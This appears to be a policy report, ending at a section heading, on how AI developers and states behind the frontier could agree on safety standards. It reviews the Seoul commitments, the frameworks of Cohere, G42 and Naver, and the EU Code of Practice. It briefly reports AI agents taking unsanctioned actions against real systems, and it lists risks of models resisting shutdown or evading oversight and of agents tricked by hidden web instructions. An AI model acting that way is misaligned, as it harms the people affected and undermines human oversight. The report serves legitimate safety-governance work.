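# How AI developers and states behind the frontier could coordinate on shared safety standards

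## The developers and states behind the frontier, and the problem they face

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do a wide range of tasks, from writing code to answering medical questions, and that companies can build into many products. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their day. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest ones, and several Chinese laboratories follow closely. Many other organisations, which this report calls intermediate-capability developers, train general-purpose models that are clearly weaker than frontier models. Most countries have no frontier developer.

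Those companies and governments still have a stake in AI safety. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon, or that attacks computer systems on its own, endangers people far from its developer's country. The second has already happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

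A safety standard is a shared rule that outsiders can check, covering how a developer assesses, tests, protects, releases or reports on a model. It is an open question whether developers and governments behind the frontier can agree on such standards and keep to them. None of them is strong enough to impose standards on the rest.

### Companies, governments and the cases in between

Mistral, in Paris, publishes the weights (the trained numbers) of most of its models, so anyone can download and run them. Cohere, in Toronto, sells systems that customers can run privately and has struck a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). South Korea's Naver tunes its HyperCLOVA X models to the Korean market, and the country also has Upstage, Motif Technologies, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. Developers in the United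 Arab Emirates, home of the technology group G42, built the Falcon models mainly around Arabic. These firms mostly sell privacy, support for local languages and independence from American suppliers. A credible safety label is therefore probably worth more to them than to a company that sells raw capability, though their business also leaves them less money to earn one.

Governments behind the frontier are usually called middle powers, a term writers use loosely. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are created, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. Such a state has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". The paper's sample of twenty jurisdictions includes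 the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UAE. It also includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Peru, which narrower definitions exclude by covering only advanced economies. Norway is not in the sample but fits the definition.

France and Canada are borderline cases. Schwab and colleagues take their test from California's Senate Bill 53, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside estimates put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below that figure, so both countries count as middle powers. One very large training run could move either country into the frontier category, even if the resulting model were mediocre.

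The United Kingdom is harder to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of "hosts no frontier developer" would seem to exclude the country, but Schwab and colleagues include it. The argument for including it is that DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American and makes decisions about money, chips and release in California. Still, the UK has hundreds of frontier researchers inside its borders, which gives its government a kind of access that the Canadian and South Korean governments lack.

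Chinese laboratories that publish their weights are a borderline case of the opposite sort. They have sometimes trailed the American leaders by very little. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Such a developer may be strictly behind the frontier, but it answers to the Chinese government, and for a middle power it is far more a supplier and a rival than a fellow member of the group.

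AI policy writers were already using the phrase "middle power" in 2025. It became politically prominent on 20 January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) described a "rupture" in the world order, in which great powers use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that countries that negotiate alone with a dominant state do so from weakness and end up competing to be the most accommodating. He proposed "variable geometry" instead, meaning different coalitions for different issues. He devoted only one sentence to cooperation on AI, about working with like-minded democracies so that nobody has to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that own the largest data centres).

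Not everyone accepts the label "middle power" even for Canada. *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World* (Kirton, 2026) suggests that the country is a principal power, or becoming one. A more serious problem for safety standards is that Carney was talking about independence and access, and did not discuss dangerous models. A few weeks later, *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, applied his argument to AI and proposed pooling development and computing first. According to the think tank, most middle powers currently care more about innovation than about governance. Anyone who wants a safety coalition therefore has to start with governments that joined the discussion for another reason.

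### How large the capability gap is

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one score, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A Google DeepMind results table lists version 5.0 scores of 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mistral's best model, Mistral Large 4, scores 26 on both that version and the slightly revised 5.0.1, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The gap has since widened slightly. On 18 November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had made a small gain over Carbon.

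The gap looks worse for Mistral when price is included. Users can choose how much a model reasons before answering, and more reasoning generally costs more. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at $1.42 per task on its lowest reasoning setting, while Mistral Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06 on its highest. A customer willing to send data to OpenAI therefore gets much better answers for less money, so Mistral has to compete on its open weights and its location.

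South Korean developers probably come closest to the leaders. In August 2026, Motif 3 scored 47 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, the two highest results from outside the United States and China, Money Today (2026) reported. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. These scores are not comparable with Mistral's 26, because Motif's 47 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Edaily, a Korean business newspaper. Other models' scores from that month offer a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 5 led with 63.1 on LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes the index without stating the version, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 in a chart described by the software developer Simon Willison. The best Korean model was therefore about sixteen points behind the leader and three behind DeepSeek's model, which cost under three cents a task.

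Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, because the firm that runs the tests has changed them. Mistral Medium 3.5 had 39.2 points on an older version, according to AI Scroll's undated post *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*, but has 5 on version 5.0.1. The same post, a weak source, gives a rare figure for Cohere, whose Command A+ had 37.2 when Claude Opus 4.8 had 61.4. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the version 5.0 tests consist mainly of English text, so a low score may understate what a Korean or Arabic model is worth to its buyers.

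The gap can also be measured by how many months ago the best models were as capable as the follower's are now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Such an estimate follows whichever open-weight model is best at the time, and those have mostly come from Chinese laboratories. In the AI Scroll comparison, Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi scored in the fifties, while those from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere scored in the high thirties. Three months may be about right for DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it is almost certainly too short for Mistral.

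Resources explain much of this. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to ECFR, and together they released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from all other countries. Sources differ on the 2025 count. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* cited Stanford's AI Index for 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives later figures from South Korea's science ministry of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models. South Korea is a distant third in both counts.

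The gap is widest in money. Brookings puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and expects five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and, it hopes, at least €20 billion from private investors. These sums are not directly comparable, and not all the American spending goes to AI, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, an American company.

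The middle powers are far behind in AI models but still have leverage, because American companies could not build their data centres without lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises against using this leverage as a threat, arguing that it would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

### What a standard could cover, and whose models

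A standard can apply to risk assessment, testing before release, and safeguards. In risk assessment, the developer writes down which serious harms the model could plausibly cause, such as help with chemical weapons, offensive hacking, or behaviour that resists correction and shutdown, and what result would count as dangerous. The developer's staff or outside evaluators then try to draw out those abilities in testing. Some tests compare people with and without access to the model to measure how much it helps them. The results inform the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or restricting the riskiest functions to customers with verified identities.

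Protecting the weights means securing them against theft, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A standard for incident reporting has to settle who must tell whom, and how serious an event must be to count. The OECD, whose definition Schwab and colleagues adopt, counts death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition excludes near misses, which is unfortunate because a near miss during testing is often the least damaging warning anyone will get.

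This list needs adapting for many developers behind the frontier. Mistral and Motif publish the weights of their best models, so there is nothing left to steal, and a determined user can remove most safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on assessment and testing before release, and a standard that frontier companies wrote for their own closed models would not reflect this.

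Coordination can also have two different aims, which proposals tend to blur. The members may want to govern their own models. Mistral, Cohere and Naver, for example, could agree on what to test and when to hold back a release, and their governments could enforce the agreement. This is within their power, but stronger and possibly more dangerous models would still be on sale from developers elsewhere. Or the members may want to set terms for frontier models used in their territory, so that OpenAI or DeepSeek must show test results or report incidents to sell there. These terms would cover the models that carry the most risk, but their success would depend on how much the companies want the market and on how Washington and Beijing respond.

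The second dependence is real. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that can lose its AI supplier through another government's decision has little leverage to negotiate over test reports.

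Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, thinks that middle-power regulation was always a marginal way to constrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. He would rather focus on governing how people deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues concede that these states cannot individually write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think they can build the practical mechanisms that support international agreements. The disagreement is mostly about setting terms for other people's models. Leicht's objection has much less force against a group that wants to govern its own models, and the two aims help each other somewhat because officials who have tested Mistral's models know better what to ask of OpenAI.

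### Why agreement is hard even among the willing

Suppose Mistral spends six weeks testing a model for biological risks, finds a problem and withholds the model. People in Seoul and Toronto are safer too, though Naver and Cohere did none of the testing. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they contributed, a public good. But Naver and Cohere do even better if they skip their own tests and release six weeks sooner. This is free riding, and companies can do it without bad faith. Each might prefer that all of them test and still leave the testing to the others. Governments face the same temptation when they decide whether to fund testing institutes or adopt strict rules that could drive a developer abroad.

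The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups seldom supply a public good unless they can coerce their members or reward them separately. Middle powers can do little to coerce one another, so they have to rely mainly on rewards. These could be benefits reserved for members, such as access to one another's test results, time on a shared computing cluster or preference in public contracts. Carney makes this type of argument when he says that "collective investments in resilience are cheaper than everyone building their own fortresses". The argument is fairly good when applied to testing, where the same expensive laboratory can serve ten countries nearly as well as one.

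Each member also has an outside option, which is what it could get by leaving. ECFR describes the obvious one, a special relationship with the United States or China in return for access to their models. Washington may attach conditions to it. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. Under the draft, governments could not belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The wording could cover a middle-power coalition that had nothing to do with China, though Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

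Somebody also has to bear the early burden, before there is a club worth joining, and scholars of international relations have debated for half a century who can. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader, since Britain was no longer able to steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He argued that the system needed a single country to stabilise it by keeping its market open to other countries' goods, lending when others stopped and rescuing banks in a panic. Later writers turned this into a general claim that cooperation depends on a dominant state, which gains enough from order to provide it while others free ride. Carney accepts much of this when he credits American hegemony with open sea lanes and a stable financial system.

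Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can outlast the dominant state. Institutions let members see how the others behave, make new bargains easier to reach and put reputations at risk, so governments keep them going out of self-interest. But his main cases were institutions that the United States had helped to build while it was dominant, and maintaining an institution is easier than founding one. Researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, similarly expect meaningful global coordination on AI only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing bodies.

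Duncan Snidal's "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985) is more encouraging for states that have to start something new. Snidal argued that a small group can supply a public good if its members gain more than they contribute, even if everyone outside the group benefits without contributing. His idea owes much to Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), in which Schelling looked for the smallest number of participants who would benefit from cooperating even if nobody else joined.

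For joint testing of the members' own models, that number may be quite low, perhaps four or five governments with competent institutes. It is higher for setting terms on frontier models, because the group needs a market that OpenAI or Google would not want to lose, and it probably could not offer one without the EU. The outsiders in Snidal's analysis merely decline to help, but the United States and China can also make offers to win over members one at a time.

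## What developers outside the frontier did with the 2024 Seoul commitments

The broadest safety agreement among AI companies so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies voluntarily adopted on 21 May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Most of the signatories were American, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists seven from other countries, all behind the frontier: Cohere, Mistral, G42, Naver, Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory that makes the Falcon models.

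### What the companies promised

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published, each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before release. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or release it. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework containing its thresholds and procedures before the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025.

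The Seoul commitments let companies set their own thresholds and withhold commercially sensitive details, and assigned nobody to check whether they complied. The definition of frontier AI was a particular problem for developers behind the frontier. It covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Mistral or Naver could publish a framework and still argue that it applied to none of the models they were selling.

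On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds and aim to have proposals ready for the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The group included the United States but not China. They had in mind risks such as a model helping someone obtain chemical weapons or evading human oversight.

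Four large developers had voluntarily agreed at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access. When the magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

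### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies that had published one, out of twenty that had signed the commitments by then. The list includes three of the seven developers behind the frontier (Naver, G42 and Cohere), but not Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. By comparison, it includes seven of the nine American companies that signed at Seoul, all except IBM and Inflection AI.

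METR may have missed a framework that a company posted only on its own website, and a company could have published one since. But a framework that specialists cannot find does little to help other developers coordinate. Mistral's absence is the most awkward, because it publishes its model weights and its home country hosted the summit that served as the deadline. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for a similar document.

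Lack of money probably explains little of this. Testing a model properly is expensive, but writing down what would count as dangerous is fairly cheap, and help was available. G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit, and METR has put free templates online.

Naver (2024) had published its framework by August 2024, six months early. G42 (2025) announced its own on 6 February 2025, four days before the French summit opened, and Cohere (2025) followed on the summit's last day.

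### What Cohere, G42 and Naver wrote

The three companies were answering the same request, but they produced very different documents. Naver has also replaced its first version.

| | Cohere, 2025 | G42, 2025 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as discrimination or insecure code | Biological weapons; offensive hacking | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life and safety, economic value or fair treatment |
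| What triggers more testing | A new model nearing launch | Cheap tests that cannot rule out a dangerous ability | Three months passing, or a sixfold rise in performance | A service in a sensitive field, or one with broad uses |
| What happens next | Cohere fixes any significant regression before launch | Stronger safeguards; otherwise restricted release or a pause in development | Safeguards, limited access or no release | Impact assessment before launch, evaluation afterwards |
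| Who decides or checks | Chief Scientist; outside security testers | Board of four company officers; yearly outside review | Board of directors | Board of directors, with a new safety centre |

Cohere (2025) openly rejects the approach the commitments asked for, describing thresholds for catastrophic abilities as one way to provide assurance and explaining why it uses another. In its view, research on biological risk focuses too narrowly on access to information, ignores the other steps in making a weapon, and does not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks it can measure today. Its criticism of the research was fair for some early studies, but it is an argument for better tests. Later in the month that Cohere published this, Anthropic reported trials that measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices.

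Cohere uses what it calls a "bright line" instead of a threshold. It considers a model ready if tests show no significant regressions compared with earlier versions. Because the comparison is always with the previous model, there is no fixed level of danger at which Cohere has to stop. A new model that refuses harmful requests as often as the old one could pass even if it gives much better help to anyone who gets past the refusals.

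Cohere also judges risk partly by who its customers are. It rates malware as unlikely "in enterprise contexts" because employers control how their staff use company software. That is reasonable for a bank's internal assistant. But when a customer runs a model privately, Cohere cannot see the data and has to rely on the customer to watch for abuse. Cohere has also published the weights of several Command models, which people can download anonymously and use without an employer's oversight.

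G42's framework is much closer to what the Seoul text described. Its biological threshold, as METR quotes it, covers a model that enables someone who knows only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or that helps design a substantially more damaging one. The thresholds come with four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of protection against theft. G42 must restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot protect the weights well enough.

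The weak part of G42's framework is how compliance is checked. Its governance board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel, all of whom work for the company whose release they might have to block. Outsiders review the framework every year, but they assess whether the policy is adequate, not whether staff followed it. G42 also promised independent audits and annual transparency reports. If published, the audits would go further than anything in Cohere's or Naver's framework.

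Naver's first framework was unusual because it took loss of control seriously, defining it as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver aimed to test frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and suggested using the amount of computing as a rough indicator of performance. For misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and need for safeguards, and said it would not release special-purpose systems with a high need.

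Naver set quarterly tests for frontier AI but no testing schedule for "hyper-scale AI", which it treated as a separate category. It defined frontier AI as having the highest capabilities available, so a model well behind the leaders would seem to be exempt from the quarterly tests. Naver may have meant to test its own best models anyway, but the document didn't make clear whether it had to.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, omits the loss-of-control category, the testing schedule and the explicit instruction not to release a high-risk system. Naver now assesses services such as its shopping agent, which may combine its own models with other companies'. The strictest category covers services that could do serious harm and are in fields that South Korea's AI law treats as high-impact. Naver assesses these before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards. Edaily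 describes the change as a move from a standard centred on performance to one that includes context, uses and impact.

Reviewing services makes sense because the same model can be harmless in a shopping assistant and dangerous in a medical one. A Naver user is also far more likely to be harmed by bad financial advice than by a biological weapon. Reviews work less well for open-weight models, such as the versions of HyperCLOVA X that Naver has released, because outsiders can build them into services that Naver will never review.

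### Whether a weaker model needs fewer tests

Full tests for biological risk need specialists and sometimes trials with volunteers. If careful testers have found that a stronger model gives no real help with a weapon, a weaker one probably gives none either, so its developer can save the cost of full tests. G42 made this reasoning a rule. If its model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have placed "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. It does in-depth evaluations only on models it cannot clear with these cheaper tests.

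METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template with blanks for companies to fill in, contains a more careful version. Under the template, quick benchmarks are enough while a developer's models remain behind the frontier of early 2024 and score substantially below both that frontier and human experts on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The models must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data. When any of these conditions fails, the developer has to start thorough evaluations and match its safeguards to the results. The developer also discusses its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months, so the switch to thorough evaluations should not come as a surprise.

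The date matters because a rule that exempted any model behind the current leaders would keep exempting followers however dangerous their models became. One of the template's sample tests asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. Developers behind today's frontier have very probably overtaken the best models of early 2024, so their exemption would have ended under the template as drafted, although a company can revise the thresholds.

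Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, set a fixed threshold for testing. If one of its models solves more than half the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic must adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests before substantial further development or public release. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a model has crossed that threshold.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, weakens the case for lighter tests. METR points out that fine-tuning can substantially improve a model's abilities, as can better prompts and added software. A model that trails in general knowledge and coding could lead in virology if someone fine-tuned it on virology. METR's template covers specialised training by the developer, but customers can also fine-tune a model after the developer has tested it.

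For open-weight models, the tested version may not be the one people use. They can remove its safeguards, combine it with newer tools and keep improving it for years. The best argument for lighter testing of these models is that someone with bad intentions would download a better one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code, uses a related argument. It exempts a model from a security requirement if a stronger open-weight model is already available, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

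This defence works for Mistral most of the time, since Chinese laboratories usually offer stronger open models. But every open-weight developer except the leader can use it, and if they all do, the whole group's safety depends on how carefully DeepSeek or Moonshot tested its latest release. Neither company signed the Seoul commitments. G42's rule also allows free-riding, because it relies on someone else having done the expensive evaluation first, but it at least requires that evaluation to exist.

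Lighter testing is riskiest for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent's performance depends on those tools, the surrounding software and how much computing it uses while it works. A weaker model with good tools can do things that a stronger model without them cannot. G42 includes tools in its in-depth evaluations, but it runs those only if a model's results on the lighter benchmarks give cause for concern. Screening with ordinary exam questions could therefore miss dangerous things a model can do with tools.

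Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how an agent behaves. A weaker agent may be easier to trick with instructions hidden in a web page, or more likely to delete the wrong files. Lighter testing is defensible for a closed chatbot whose developer controls the tools and watches how people use it. But the developer of an open-weight model that people will turn into agents should test it with fine-tuning and tools, even if a dozen models score higher.

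### What the Paris and New Delhi summits added

The companies' frameworks and the governments' proposals on shared thresholds were due by the French summit. The governments did not agree on any thresholds. About sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, and the British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

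This left no agreed figure or definition for comparing or judging the company frameworks. Cohere could decline to set a catastrophic threshold, and G42 could write its own. France, meanwhile, used the summit to attract investment in data centres, which may help explain why Mistral came under little public pressure at home over its missing framework.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration, which was easier to agree on because it was voluntary and mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen also joined foreign companies in making a new set of voluntary commitments. They promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages and local settings.

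The host country's developers thus signed up to a text very different from Seoul's, with no thresholds and no promise to hold back a model. The work on languages could still help with safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi, and a developer in Bengaluru is better placed to find that out than one in San Francisco. G42 had a similar idea in 2025, when it wrote that models made for Arabic or Hindi "may be tested in those languages", but that wording does not commit it to testing them.

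### What a promise without penalties changed

The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments had some effect. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, it studied three. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the month after the Paris summit, had at least eleven. G42 and Cohere published their frameworks within a week of the deadline, and G42's announcement mentioned the Seoul promise. Cohere thinks current research on catastrophic risk is immature, so it is hard to believe that it would have published a "Frontier Model Framework" on the last day of a government summit without the Seoul commitments.

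Defenders of the commitments also argue that they created a common template. METR's comparison supports this. It identifies nine elements that recur across the frameworks, including capability thresholds, protection of weights and conditions for halting development, and sets them beside matching passages from the EU Code and California's Senate Bill 53. Lawmakers could adopt the idea of a published safety framework from companies that were already writing them. A shared template also makes omissions easy to see, such as Cohere's lack of a rule for halting development.

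But the frameworks are most alike on the least demanding elements. All twelve companies describe some safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan to update the framework. Only nine, all but Naver, Cohere and the American chipmaker Nvidia, have capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Of the three frameworks from developers behind the frontier, only G42's includes both thresholds and halting conditions.

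Even a threshold may be too vague for outsiders to check. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model "could facilitate" a cyberattack, to use G42's wording. xAI, by contrast, will release a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. That limit may be wrong, but outsiders with access to the questions could check whether a model had passed.

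Missing the deadline carried no formal penalty. Mistral could keep selling its models on the same terms, and the commitments gave Naver and Cohere no advantage over it for publishing. Naver also didn't need the other signatories' consent when it dropped its testing schedule in 2026, since the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops.

Senate Bill 53 removes some of that freedom by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But Mistral and Cohere probably fall below the law's computing threshold, so they will have to keep their promises only if another government or a large enough group of customers insists on it.

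## The European Union's binding rules and how far other jurisdictions followed

The European Union has gone furthest in turning such promises into law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so Cohere and Naver must obey it when they sell there, as Mistral must. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules on these models.

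### What the AI Act requires of a model developer

According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training material. These duties help customers and copyright holders more than they address the risk of dangerous models. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation.

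Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The open-source exemption does not cover these models, so Mistral cannot avoid these duties by publishing its weights.

The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these abilities are hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. As Schwab and colleagues explain, a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

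To estimate training computation, researchers usually multiply six by the number of parameters (weights) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. A developer can therefore build a better model than its last one and still drop below the threshold.

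### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act states these duties briefly, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only official European standards can do so, and none exist yet for general-purpose models.

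The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text of the safety chapter, which contains ten commitments. A developer starts by writing a safety framework, much as companies promised to do at Seoul. The framework must set out risk levels, the safeguards for each level, and an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next level. The developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and review the framework at least once a year while it has a model on the market.

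The developer then lists the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory:

- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulating large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer works out how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, if necessary by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. This addresses the main weakness of the light screening that G42 and others use. The chapter suggests at least twenty working days for most evaluations. The developer normally also has to bring in outside evaluators. A developer that searches properly and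 finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. It must set measurable levels of risk, with at least one above what the model has reached, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem. The developer still chooses the levels, as under the Seoul commitments, but must now justify them to a regulator. Cohere, which declined to set a catastrophic threshold in 2025, would need one for biological weapons if it followed this chapter for a model with systemic risk.

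Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and opening access in stages. They must withstand attempts to remove them, given how the developer releases the model. This is very hard to achieve with open weights, because nobody has a dependable way to make refusals survive fine-tuning. The developer must also protect unreleased weights against insiders and outside criminals. The chapter describes the outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

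The developer must normally give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge whether a test measured what the developer claims. Developers update the report every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a replacement is imminent. They can release a model without the AI Office approving the report first.

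The remaining commitments cover the company's organisation and what happens after release. Someone in senior management must monitor risk without also running research or products. The developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. It must also keep detailed records, and publish summaries of its framework and model reports where this helps reduce the risks.

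Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, get modest relief. They still have to test their models, but they can put less detail in their model reports, let one board member oversee risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. EU law usually counts a company as medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, so Mistral has probably outgrown at least that category.

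The exemptions for weaker models matter more. A developer does not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. It can also skip outside evaluations and the six-monthly updates if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from trivial differences, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question. The developer must also have no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

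A developer can use a reference model only if it knows that model well, including relevant details of its design and safeguards. Mistral can therefore compare a new model with its own earlier ones, but not with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI keeps the weights and design secret. G42's rule is looser on this point.

This condition gives followers a reason to cooperate. If Cohere shared its weights, test results and design details with Mistral in confidence, Mistral could rely on Cohere's assessment and avoid repeating much of the work. Only companies willing to share would gain, so this would be a club benefit. However, a loophole lets any model that was on the market before the Code's publication serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

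### Who signed, and who has the heavier duties

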